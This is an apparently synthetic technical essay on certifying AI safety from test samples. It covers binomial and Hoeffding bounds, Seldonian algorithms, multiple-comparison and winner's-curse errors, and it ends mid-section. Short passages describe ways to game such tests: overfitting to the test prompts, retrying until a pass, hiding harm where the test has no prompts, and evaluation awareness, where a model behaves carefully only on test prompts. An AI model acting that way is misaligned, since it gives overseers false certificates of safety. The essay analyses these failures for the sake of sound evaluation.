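# When the optimizer knows the safety test it must pass

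## What it means for an optimizer to know its test

In machine learning, a safety test is a fixed rule that passes or fails a model based on test data. A pass is meant to show that the model meets some requirement, such as a chatbot giving harmful answers to fewer than 1% of users' prompts. That percentage includes prompts nobody has written yet, so a tester has to estimate it from a sample. The chatbot's developers usually know the rule well before anyone draws the sample, and they can search for a model that will pass.

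Often the optimizer knows the test by design. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a public certification scheme for AI systems in which an authority sets and publishes the acceptable failure rate in advance. A system passes only if a statistical upper limit on its failure rate does not exceed that figure, and a developer whose system fails can retrain it and apply again. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes learning algorithms with the test built in. These algorithms, called Seldonian, search for a model likely to pass the test and then run the test on it. If the model fails, the program returns No Solution Found instead of a model.

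The optimizer is whatever does the searching, whether a training algorithm, a developer, or both. The candidate is the single model the search produces for testing. "Knowing" a test means only that information about the test feeds into the search, so even a very short program can know a test in this sense.

### The 299-prompt test

In a simple example, a tester gives the model 299 prompts drawn at random from the kind it will receive in use. The model passes if none of its answers are harmful and fails otherwise. The test is meant to check the requirement that the true harm rate, the share of harmful answers across all the prompts the model would ever receive, is below 1%.

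A model that does harm on exactly 1% of prompts gets through one random prompt cleanly with probability 0.99, and through 299 with probability 0.99^299, or 0.0495. The test needs at least 299 prompts to bring this probability below 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same number for tests in which people try to provoke harmful output, and shows that rarer harms require many more clean prompts, about 3,000 for a harm rate of 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

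| True harm rate | Chance of passing 299 prompts | Does the model meet the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | no |
| 1% | 5% | no |
| 0.5% | 22% | yes |
| 0.1% | 74% | yes |
| 0.01% | 97% | yes |

Three outcomes matter here. A model that meets the requirement and passes gets a correct pass. A model that breaks the requirement and passes gets a false certificate. A model that meets the requirement and fails suffers a wrongful failure, and the table shows how common these are: a model with a harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, fails more than three times out of four. (An unsafe model that fails is the remaining case, and it causes no trouble.)

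The error level, δ, is the largest allowed probability that a candidate that violates the requirement passes one test. Here δ is 5%. The unsafe model most likely to pass has a harm rate of 1%. A model with a harm rate of 2% passes only about once in 420 tests.

It is easy to read more into δ than it contains. Thomas and colleagues point out that a given model either is safe or isn't, so it makes no sense to speak of a 95% probability that this particular model is safe. The chance lies in the data. They write the condition as

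Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is whatever the procedure returns when it runs on those data, and g is a measure that goes above zero when a model breaks the requirement. If someone ran the whole procedure on a great many fresh data sets, at most a share δ of the runs would return an unsafe model. (Runs that end in No Solution Found count as safe.)

The share of unsafe models among those that pass can also differ from δ. Suppose a developer submits nine models with a harm rate of 1% for every one with a harm rate of 0.1%. About 38% of the models that pass will break the requirement, even though each unsafe model had less than a 5% chance of passing.

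### Exact, cautious and approximate bounds

Requiring no harmful answers on 299 prompts is the same as requiring a 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate to be below 1%. Such a bound is a number computed from the data that lies above the true harm rate with at least 95% probability. After a run with no harmful answers, the exact bound is the harm rate u at which such a run would have a probability of 5%. Solving (1 − u)^299 = 0.05 gives u = 0.997%, so the model passes. With one harmful answer, the bound rises to about 1.6%, and the model fails.

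Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. For k harmful answers out of m, it equals the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies it to prompts that set up a language model as a filter against attacks, counting a missed attack as the harm. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use a shortcut when a trial shows no cases of a side effect. They put the upper limit of the risk at 3 divided by the number of patients. For 299 patients that gives 1.003%, very close to the exact figure.

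The exact bound works because each answer is either harmful or not. Plenty of harms come in amounts instead, such as money lost or the severity of a patient's low blood sugar. For these there is Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Given m independent measurements that all fall within a range of width b, it yields

upper bound = sample mean + b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

This bound is distribution-free, meaning it holds whatever pattern the measurements follow within their range, so the tester need not guess whether harm is spread evenly or concentrated in a few cases. The bound is wide because the formula allows for the most variable measurements possible within that range, and measurements vary far less when harm is rare. With b = 1, 299 clean prompts give an upper bound of 7.1%, compared with 1% from the exact bound. To get below 1% with this formula, a model would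 need a clean run of 14,979 prompts.

Levy and Perl rely on Hoeffding's inequality, which can require a great many samples. In their example, they want to certify an automatic braking system to a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence. This would take about 2.3 × 10^18 samples, even if none of them failed. They count it as an advantage that the developer can compute the necessary sample size beforehand.

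So many people use an approximate bound. The usual one comes from Student's t-test, and UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a University of Massachusetts tutorial on this kind of procedure, gives it as

upper bound = sample mean + (s / √m) × t

where s is the standard deviation of the measurements in the sample and t is the 1 − δ percentile of Student's t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom (about 1.65 for 299 measurements and δ = 5%). Because s comes from the data, calm data give a tight bound. The formula assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. That is nearly true for large samples of well-behaved measurements. Thomas and colleagues defend the approximation on practical grounds: distribution-free bounds can demand more data than anyone has, and medical researchers use t-tests all the time.

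The t-test bound does badly on the 299 prompts. If every answer is harmless, s is zero and so is the bound, which implies that the model never does harm. Two harmless answers would give the same bound. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, single out this collapse to zero width in their case against normal approximations for small language-model tests. A run with one harmful answer is a bigger problem, because the bound is then (1 + 1.65)/299, or 0.89%, and the model passes. A tester who swaps the exact bound for the t-test therefore tolerates one harmful answer without saying so. A model with a true harm rate of 1% now passes about 20% of the time, although the stated δ is still 5%.

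Bowyer and colleagues don't recommend the exact bound either, since they find it wider than necessary. They suggest Wilson's interval, among other replacements, an approximation that works much better near zero. With it, 268 clean prompts would be enough to pass, and a model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass 6.8% of the time. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for an error bar on a leaderboard, but it is harder to accept for a certificate, because the difference from the exact bound is entirely in the unsafe direction.

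### Slack and conservatism

Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test go wrong in opposite directions here, and the two errors need separate names.

Conservatism is the amount by which a valid bound overstates the true harm rate. If a model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a clean run, the exact bound overstates its harm rate by 0.9 percentage points and Hoeffding's by 7. The developer then throws away a good model or runs thousands more prompts, which reduces usefulness but not safety. A model with a 1% harm rate has a chance of roughly 1 in 10^65 of getting through the 14,979 prompts that Hoeffding's inequality requires without causing harm.

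More data restores some of the lost usefulness. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic to bound the output of reactor simulations, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, measured the effect on a distribution whose 99th percentile they already knew. The highest of 299 runs, used as the upper limit, overshot the true value by 23.6% on average. Using the fifth-highest of 913 runs, at the same level of confidence, reduced the overshoot to 10.7%.

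Slack is any room for a candidate to pass the test while breaking the requirement the test stands for. The 299-prompt test's designers openly accepted 5% slack, but the t-test adds another 15 points that nobody announced.

The prompts can also introduce slack, even if the formula is unchanged. Test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt in a family safely will tend to handle the others safely. Kaur recommends modelling these families with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family. If the 299 prompts come from a dozen families of about 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, then under this distribution a candidate with an overall harm rate of 1% has about a 23% chance of a clean run.

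If the test uses a conservative bound, an optimizer searching for a model that passes can do little except reduce the harm or request more data. If the test leaves room for unsafe models to pass, the same search can end at one, and this is more likely when unsafe models are also more useful or easier to find.

### Five ways to know a test

How much of the slack a search can reach depends on what it knows. Each kind of knowledge does something different to the 299-prompt test:

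- An optimizer that knows the rule can discard candidates that look likely to fail and put its effort into getting the harm rate well below 1%.
- One that has the test items, the 299 prompts themselves, can train a model to answer exactly those prompts safely and leave the rest of its behaviour as it was.
- Earlier verdicts tell the optimizer when to try again, and a 1% model that gets 14 attempts, with fresh prompts each time, will more likely than not pass at least once.
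- If the optimizer knows which of the test's assumptions are weak, for example that all the prompts are in English while the users write in many languages, it can settle on a model whose harm lies where the test has no prompts.
- Knowledge of the moment of testing can sit in the model itself (researchers call this evaluation awareness), and such a model can answer the 299 prompts carefully and other prompts less so.

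Knowing the test's rule does not seem to change what a pass means, which is that a candidate that broke the requirement had at most a 5% chance of passing. Suppose a search compares a million models using full knowledge of the rule and, before anyone draws the prompts, settles on one with a true harm rate of 1%. The search could not tailor that model to the 299 random prompts, so the model passes with probability 0.99^299, the same as a model with a 1% harm rate chosen at random. UMass states more generally that the guarantee holds however the search finds its candidate, as long as the search has not used the data that the test will use.

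The argument holds only if those prompts are a fair sample of real use and the model treats them as it would any others. It also covers only one test. Within those limits, a designer can let the search optimize directly for the bound. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) does this for a replacement model that must not do noticeably worse than the current one on any of eight slices of the data. On development data, the search subtracts the same statistical margin that certification will subtract later, plus a little extra, and keeps only candidates that still clear the limit. Certification then uses fresh observations.

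## Choosing a candidate by predicting the safety test

Subtracting the certification margin during the search amounts to predicting the result of the safety test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a reinforcement learning algorithm built around that prediction. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each situation. One of the paper's examples is a policy that chooses which advertisement each visitor to a website sees. A company already runs such a policy and has records of how visitors responded. The algorithm uses those records to search for a better policy, and returns one only if it passes the safety test.

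This test sets a minimum for performance, whereas the 299-prompt test set a maximum for harm. Each record, or trajectory, lists the situations, actions and rewards of one episode. The trajectory's return is its total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's performance is the return it would earn on average. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error level δ. In the 2015 experiments, the minimum was an estimate of the existing policy's performance, and δ was 5%. With that δ, a candidate passes if a 95% lower confidence bound on its performance reaches the minimum.

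### Judging a new policy from old records

The algorithm first puts a fifth of the trajectories into the candidate data and the rest into the safety data. The search can use the candidate data any number of times. The algorithm uses the safety data only once, to test the candidate after the search has chosen a single one. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns No Solution Found and the company keeps its old policy.

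All the trajectories come from the old policy, but the test concerns a policy that nobody has run. Importance sampling gets around this by giving more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often:

weight = product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the action taken) / (old policy's probability of that action)

The average of weight times return then estimates the new policy's performance. If the old policy produces a trajectory with probability p and the new policy would produce it with probability q, the trajectory's weight is q/p. On average it contributes p × (q/p) × return, or q × return, which is what it would contribute if the new policy had been running. Probabilities that depend only on the environment, such as the chance that a particular person visits the website, are factors in both p and q, so they cancel in q/p.

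The weights can vary enormously. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the new policy would take the first action 80% of the time. A trajectory that takes the first action at every step has a weight of 1.6^20, or about 12,000. Only about one trajectory in a million does this under the old policy, so most data sets contain none, but when one does appear, it dominates the estimate.

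Thomas and colleagues tried three lower bounds on these weighted returns. The first is related to Hoeffding's inequality, caps the largest values, and holds for any distribution. The other two come from Student's t-test and the bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how much the average varies. Both are tighter but only approximately valid, and Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on them "semi-safe".

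### Predicting the bound

During the search, the algorithm has to work out from the candidate data what bound a policy would get on the safety data. With the t-test, the prediction is

predicted lower bound = mean − (s / √m) × t

The mean and the standard deviation s come from the candidate data, but m is the number of trajectories in the safety data. Suppose there are 100 candidate trajectories and 400 safety trajectories, and a policy's weighted returns have a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 1. The bound would be 0.43 for 100 trajectories, but the predicted bound for 400 is 0.52. If the minimum is 0.5, the algorithm predicts that this policy will pass.

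The search then maximizes a score with two parts:

score = predicted performance, if the predicted bound reaches the minimum

score = predicted bound, otherwise

This rule favours the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass the safety test. If no policy seems likely to pass, it favours the one closest to passing. The rule predicts performance using a variant of importance sampling that is slightly biased but varies much less than the ordinary version. A biased estimate would be a poor basis for certifying that a policy is safe, but here it only helps choose the candidate.

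The 2015 paper points out that any other learning algorithm could choose the candidate instead, including one designed without considering the test. The only loss would be the chance to avoid candidates that are bound to fail.

### The Seldonian version and its doubled margin

High Confidence Policy Improvement guards against one bad outcome, a drop in performance. The Seldonian framework of 2019 lets users define which outcomes count as bad. Its condition is Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, and users supply a function that estimates g from data, without needing to know the value of g for any particular model. They can also set several constraints, each with its own δ.

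The data split and the single test carry over. A candidate passes if the t-test's upper bound on g, computed from the safety data, is zero or less. During the search, however, Thomas and colleagues require

mean + 2 × (s / √m) × t ≤ 0

on the candidate data, where the mean and s describe the estimates of g and m is still the size of the safety data. The margin is twice as wide as the one in the test. They explain that if the predictions are too optimistic, the algorithm will often return No Solution Found when it could have returned a safe model.

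Suppose harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the average must not exceed 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.2, and there are 400 safety measurements. The margin in the safety test is then 0.0165, so a candidate passes if its average harm on the safety data is 0.0835 or less. If the search used the same margin, it could choose a candidate with an estimated average of 0.0835. Even if that estimate were accurate, the average on the safety data would be as likely to fall above 0.0835 as below it, so the candidate would pass half the time. If the search doubles the margin, it must find a candidate with an estimated average of 0.067 or less, and a candidate whose true average is 0.067 passes about 95% of the time. In general, if the estimate is accurate and the average on the safety data is approximately normal, doubling the margin raises the chance of passing from one half to 1 − δ.

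Estimates from the candidate data are rarely that accurate. With 100 candidate measurements, the standard error is 0.02. If the true harm is one standard error higher than estimated, the candidate chosen with the doubled margin has a true harm of 0.087 and passes the safety test about 36% of the time. The candidate chosen with the single margin has a true harm of 0.1035, which breaks the requirement, and passes only about 2% of the time.

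The factor of 2 is a design choice, and no theorem depends on it. An earlier version of the same work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), widened the margin by a factor of √2 when using Hoeffding's inequality.

UMass Amherst's *Candidate Selection*, a programming tutorial on the method, uses the Powell optimizer, which doesn't accept constraints, so the tutorial builds the constraint into the score as a barrier. A model predicted to pass gets its normal accuracy score, while one predicted to fail gets −100,000 minus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds zero. The large penalty ensures that no model predicted to fail can outrank one predicted to pass, however accurate the failing model is. Subtracting the excess makes the score rise as a failing model gets closer to passing, which guides the optimizer toward models predicted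 to pass.

### Why knowing the rule is harmless here

Both algorithms use the test's full rule, including its formula, its error level and the amount of data it will run on. A short proof shows that this cannot raise the rate of false certificates above δ.

Write D1 for the candidate data, D2 for the safety data, and θ for a candidate. The test computes an upper bound U(θ, D2) on g(θ) and passes the candidate if the bound is zero or less. The proof has two premises:

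- Independence: D2 is statistically independent of D1 and of anything else that went into the search.
- Validity: for any candidate chosen without D2, the probability that U(θ, D2) falls below g(θ) is at most δ.

Take any particular set of candidate data. The search turns it into one candidate θ. (If the search also uses random numbers, count them as part of D1.) If g(θ) is zero or less, the candidate meets the requirement, and there can be no false certificate. If g(θ) is above zero, a false certificate requires U(θ, D2) ≤ 0 < g(θ), which means that the bound has fallen below the quantity it is supposed to bound. By independence, D2 has the same distribution whatever D1 turned out to be, so by validity this happens with probability at most δ. The same holds for every possible D1, and averaging over all of them gives

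Pr(false certificate) ≤ δ × Pr(the candidate is unsafe) ≤ δ

The argument holds however the search works, even if the search contains a copy of the test's code or belongs to a developer who would be happy to get an unsafe model certified.

The middle term of the inequality shows that knowing the rule can even help. If it helps a search enough that only one candidate in ten is unsafe, then at most 0.5% of runs will end in a false certificate when δ is 5%. The bound reaches 5% only when the search proposes an unsafe candidate every time.

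*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) applies this argument to a more complicated problem, choosing which members of a network should receive a treatment when treating one member also affects others. The method generates candidate allocations from one half of the data and calculates its safety bounds from the other half. Its guarantee covers any finite set of candidates, provided that the second half was not used to generate them. One of its search methods also imposes the safety limit on the first half, but the paper notes that this early check "carries no guarantee".

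Validity is more doubtful than independence, because the bound has to be valid for every candidate the search might choose, including odd ones. Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound for any harm that stays within a known range, but a t-test does not. A search that predicts the result of a t-test could drift towards models whose harm is rare but severe, where the t-test errs most, even without using the safety data.

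### Aiming below the limit

The 299-prompt test shows the benefit of knowing the rule. A search given only the requirement, a harm rate below 1%, could reasonably stop at a model with a harm rate of 0.9%, which would pass the test only about 7% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a model needs a harm rate of about 0.035%, or one harmful answer in 2,800.

Safer models are often less useful, for example because they refuse more harmless requests. Suppose a developer can choose among four models, and a model that fails the test is worth nothing. The usefulness scores below are invented for illustration.

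| True harm rate | Chance of passing | Usefulness if it passes | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 7% | 100 | 7 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 95 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 85 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 60 | 58 |

All four models meet the requirement. A developer who ignores the test would choose the first, while one who takes it into account would choose the third, whose harm rate is a ninth of the first's. The published algorithms are cruder because they treat the prediction as pass or fail instead of weighting usefulness by the chance of passing, but their doubled margin still leads them to favor models with lower harm rates.

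Aiming well also changes how much an outsider can infer from a pass. In the earlier mix of nine 1% models to every 0.1% model, about 38% of passes were false certificates. If the search reverses that ratio, the share falls to 0.7%, even though the test is the same.

### When the candidate data mislead the search

Predicting whether a model will pass the safety test requires an estimate of its harm rate, and the candidate data may be too few to provide one. If the test uses 299 prompts and these are four fifths of the data, only about 75 remain for choosing a candidate. A model with a harm rate of 1% has a 47% chance of producing no harmful output on 75 prompts, so such a result is weak evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1%.

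A wide search makes this worse. Suppose it compares 50 models that all do harm on 3% of prompts. By luck, about five of them will give no harmful answers on the 75 candidate prompts, and the search will choose one of those five. That model has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of passing the 299-prompt test, so the procedure will nearly always return No Solution Found.

This is overfitting, because the search has adapted to chance patterns in the candidate data that the safety data don't share. Thomas and colleagues found that their basic search tended to overfit when there were few trajectories. It would choose a policy predicted to perform exceptionally well and pass the safety test easily, and the policy would then fail. Such failures reduce usefulness but not safety, because the safety test doesn't use the prediction.

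Their remedy limits how far the search can move from the existing policy. Instead of a new policy π, it considers mixtures

απ + (1 − α)π₀

where π₀ is the existing policy and α lies between 0 and 1. If the existing policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture must take it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. A small α also keeps the importance weights under control. In the coin-tossing example, a policy that always took the first action could give a trajectory a weight of 2^20, about a million. With α at 0.1, the largest possible weight is 1.1^20, or less than 7.

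But a small α also rules out most of the improvement, so the algorithm chooses α by k-fold cross-validation. It divides the candidate data into k parts, with k at most 20. For each value of α, it searches for the best policy using all the parts but one, scores that policy on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been left out once. It then picks the α with the highest total score and runs the search again on all the candidate data. Each left-out part stands in for the safety test, so an α that lets the search fit chance patterns in the data scores badly. The whole process uses only the candidate data, so the proof still applies.

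### Results in experiments

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Thomas and colleagues ran the single-use version of their algorithm on it 100 times for each of several amounts of data. With 50 trajectories and the bound that holds for any distribution, the algorithm never changed the policy. With 900, it could find and certify an improvement. K-fold cross-validation reduced this to 400, with 80 for the search and 320 for the test. The approximate bounds needed fewer trajectories, and with 5,000 all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

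The paper also reports how often the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe. In Mountain Car this happened less than 0.6% of the time, against the 5% allowed, whichever bound and search method the algorithm used. It never happened in a small grid maze or in the advertising task, though the advertising curves average only ten runs. These counts come from a version of the algorithm that runs repeatedly and reuses its test data, so they are indirect evidence about the single-use version. The proof would lead one to expect low rates, since a good search seldom proposes an unsafe policy.

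The 2019 experiments covered other kinds of harm. In one, Thomas and colleagues predicted the grades of 43,303 Brazilian university students from nine entrance exams. They wanted the average prediction error for men and for women to differ by no more than 0.05 grade points, with δ at 5%. Ordinary linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 points. Three variants of the Seldonian algorithm had gaps between 0.01 and 0.03, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

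The more common way to discourage such a gap is to penalize it in the score, but the result depends on the penalty's weight. The gap was still 0.26 points with a weight of 0.1 and fell to 0.04 with a weight of 1. A user has no obvious way to know the right weight beforehand. Two of the Seldonian variants included the same penalties, but a badly chosen weight did no damage there because the safety test came afterwards.

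The Seldonian algorithms returned a model in all 43,303 runs of this experiment, each of which left a different student out of the training data. Because any two runs shared the data of all but two students, the runs together are closer to a single trial than to 43,303 independent ones, and they provide little evidence about the error level.

A companion experiment is better evidence on that point. The researchers trained the algorithms on 250 training sets at each of many sizes to predict whether a student's grades would average above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms violated the chosen definition less than 5% of the time in every case. Two existing methods designed for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one definition, and with small training sets they often violated even the definitions they were built to enforce.

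The third experiment tested insulin dosing for a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. A formula with two adjustable numbers set the dose before each meal, and the algorithm had to improve on a doctor's initial range for those numbers without making low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials at each amount of data, the Seldonian algorithm never returned a change that made low blood sugar more common. With no errors in 200 trials, the exact binomial bound puts the true error rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence. An ordinary algorithm choosing from the same options often made low blood sugar more common when data were scarce, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

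The guarantee had little downside here. The Seldonian algorithm began to return changes frequently at about 75 days of data, roughly when the ordinary algorithm became 95% reliable, and by five months it always returned one. Time spent with high blood sugar rose, though, because the constraint didn't cover it. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm stayed within that limit in all 32 trials.

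The insulin experiment, however, didn't split the data. It had only 27 options, all fixed before the data came in, so the algorithm tested each one on the full data at a stricter error level of about 0.18%. The results support the general aim of limiting harm with a stated probability, but they don't show how well a search can predict the result of the safety test.

### The price of the split

An algorithm that holds back most of its data needs a lot of data to return a model, and the amount depends heavily on the bound. In an artificial hiring problem from Thomas and colleagues, an algorithm using Hoeffding's inequality needed data on about 300,000 past applicants to return a model more than half the time. With the t-test, about 10,000 were enough. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes a software package that applies the method to models including deep neural networks.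 In its house-price example, which uses artificial data, the algorithm needed about 1,000 data points before it could return a model. Ordinary linear regression always returned a model, but the model always broke the fairness constraint.

Nobody has a general rule for dividing the data between the candidate search and the safety test. The 2015 algorithm and the grade predictor give a fifth to the search, while UMass Amherst's *Safety Test* gives it 40%, calls that number arbitrary and says the best division is an open question. Giving the search more data helps it choose a better candidate, but leaves less for the safety test, which widens the margin the candidate has to clear.

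An application that already has a working policy can keep using it if a candidate fails the test. A developer with no such fallback is worse off, because No Solution Found doesn't show how to repair the model. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this as the difference between certification and regulation: a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns, but it can't constrain a model that someone else has already trained.

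Later work tries to waste fewer searches. *SNPL* (2025) observes that when data are noisy and there are many candidate policies, the one that looks safe on the first part of the data often fails on the second. *CSPI-MT* (2024) studies simple policies that treat everyone above some cutoff, and argues that users return to their old policy too often because the safety tests are weak. It uses a more powerful test and applies it to several candidates. In trials designed to provoke mistakes, the method kept the rate of adopting a worse policy to the chosen error level, even with moderate amounts of data.

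## Using the same data to choose and to certify

Splitting the data leaves less for both the search and the test, but using all of it for both can raise the risk of returning an unsafe policy. Thomas and colleagues illustrate this with a search that tests two policies on the full data and returns one that passes. Each test can wrongly pass an unsafe policy with probability δ, and an error in either test can make the search return an unsafe policy, so the overall error rate can be as large as 2δ.

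This is the multiple comparisons problem, and it grows with the number of candidates. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

error rate ≤ min(1, δ × number of candidates)

Thomas and colleagues (2017) warn that the error rate can reach this limit. With 20 candidates and a δ of 5%, the limit is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the test guarantees nothing.

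The 299-prompt test comes fairly close to that. Suppose a developer has 20 models that each do harm on 1% of prompts, and their failures are independent. Each model has a 4.95% chance of a clean run on the same 299 prompts. The probability that all 20 fail the test is 0.9505^20, or 0.36, so at least one passes about 64% of the time. A developer who submits whichever model passed will get a false certificate that often, even though the test's stated δ is 5%.

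The result depends on how much the models' failures overlap. Near-copies that do harm on the same prompts pass or fail together, so the chance that any of them passes stays at 5%.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates and tests each candidate at that stricter level. The last column of the table shows how many clean prompts each model then needs.

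| Number of 1% models | Chance that at least one passes 299 prompts | Clean prompts needed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 299 |
| 2 | 10% | 368 |
| 20 | 64% | 597 |
| 100 | 99% | 757 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 1,673 |

The correction is surprisingly cheap, because the number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But the count has to include every model the search could have chosen, and training chooses from an enormous set. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings. Correcting for all of them would take about 1.1 trillion clean prompts. (PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this count by giving some candidates more weight than others.)

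### Training on the test items

An unsafe model needs luck to pass if the developer only compares finished models, but not if the developer trains on the test items. In the extreme case, a program could store the 299 test prompts, refuse those, and answer everything else without restraint. It would be certain to pass, even if it did harm on half of all other prompts.

The exact bound would still be 0.997% for this program. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound is valid only for a model fixed before the prompts were drawn. Once training has fitted a model to particular prompts, its answers to them are no longer a random sample of its behaviour.

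Real training is rarely that extreme, since a model that learns to refuse 299 harmful requests will probably refuse some similar ones too. But the model would pass the test whether it had learned a general habit of refusing or 299 separate answers, and only testing it on new prompts can show which it learned.

### The winner's curse

Even when nothing has been trained on the test items, the best score in a group usually overstates true performance. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) analyses this problem using randomized trials of several treatments. A treatment's average result is a fair estimate of its true effect if someone chose the treatment before seeing the results. But the treatment with the best result is more likely to be one whose effect the trial overestimated. If a government adopts it, the effect will tend to be smaller than it was in the trial. Statisticians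 call this the winner's curse.

Choosing the best of the 20 models and estimating its harm rate from the same 299 prompts makes the estimate too low. Each model has a true harm rate of 1% and gives about three harmful answers on those prompts. The best-scoring model gives only 0.37 harmful answers on average, for an estimated harm rate of 0.13%, about an eighth of the true rate.

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this, so its coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value, can fall far below the stated level. Andrews and colleagues study policies whose scores are independent and normally distributed. If all the policies are equally good, the usual 95% interval around the winner's score contains the true value 95% of the time with two policies, 78% with ten and 28% with fifty.

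The figure for two policies understates the problem, because nearly all the misses are optimistic. A certificate uses a one-sided bound, so only optimistic misses count against it. A 95% one-sided bound has 90% coverage with two policies, 60% with ten and 8% with fifty.

The winner's curse is worst when the candidates are close together. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 2,000 data sets at each of three signal strengths and computed ordinary 90% intervals for the winner. The intervals covered the true value 89% of the time when the signal was strong, 78% when it was moderate, and less than 1% when there was none. A candidate that is clearly the best wins almost every time, so luck has little effect on the choice. A training run often ends with a choice among saved versions of one model that differ only slightly, so luck has more effect on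 which one wins.

The correction can be large in real data too. When Andrews and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on matching charitable donations, their corrected estimates for the best-performing treatment fell below the lower end of the ordinary confidence interval.

### Intervals for every candidate at once

One remedy is to make the intervals wide enough to be right about all the candidates together:

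Pr( every candidate's true value lies in its interval ) ≥ 1 − δ

If the intervals for all the candidates are correct, so is the interval for the one selected, however it was selected. Such intervals are called simultaneous. Richard Berk and four colleagues developed this approach in 2013 for regression, where analysts often look at the data before deciding which variables to include. The intervals remain valid even if the analyst chose by instinct and kept no record of how.

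This method makes the interval wider. For independent normal scores, the 95% interval extends 2.24 standard errors either side of the score with two candidates, 2.80 with ten and 3.28 with fifty, compared with 1.96 for a single candidate chosen in advance. The winner's interval is this wide even if the winner was clearly ahead of the other candidates. Computation can also be a problem. According to *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (Dzemski, Okui and Wang, 2025), Berk's group put the limit of their own method at about 20 dimensions.

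Simultaneous intervals can also be reliable on average but less reliable when the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate had a true value of 4 and all the others 0, and used Bonferroni to get 90% intervals. The winner's interval contained its true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. When the wrong candidate wins and its interval misses, they describe the analyst as "wrong twice", about who is best and about how good the winner is.

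The gap can be far wider in a safety test. Suppose 19 of 20 candidates never do harm and one, the most useful, does harm on 1% of prompts. A search picks the model with the fewest harmful answers on 597 prompts and breaks ties by usefulness. It will pick the unsafe model only if that model gives no harmful answers, a result that also passes the test. The procedure therefore gives a false certificate only 0.25% of the time, but the unsafe model is certain to pass whenever it is picked.

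### Conditioning on the choice

A stricter guarantee closes this gap by requiring the interval to be right in the cases where a particular candidate wins:

Pr( the true value of S lies in its interval | S = k ) ≥ 1 − δ, for every candidate k

Here S is the candidate chosen using the data, and the bar means "given that". This is called conditional coverage. It implies ordinary coverage, because an interval that contains the true value often enough for each possible choice of S also does so overall.

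*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) uses a small example to show how choosing and testing effects with the same data raises the error rate. Researchers measure many effects, and each measurement Y is normally distributed around the true effect with a standard deviation of 1. They follow up only the large measurements, with Y above 1 or below −1, and declare an effect real if Y is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the true effect is zero, Y passes the first cutoff about 32% of the time and the second 5% of the time. Among the zero effects that the researchers follow up, the error rate is therefore 5/32, or about 16%. To bring it back to 5%, they have to raise the second cutoff from 1.96 to 2.41.

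The higher cutoff comes from the distribution of Y given that it has passed the first filter. The same method works for the winner of a contest. Given that the winner beat a runner-up that scored l, its score follows a normal distribution with everything below l cut off. The analyst can then find the true values that make the observed score plausible under this truncated distribution.

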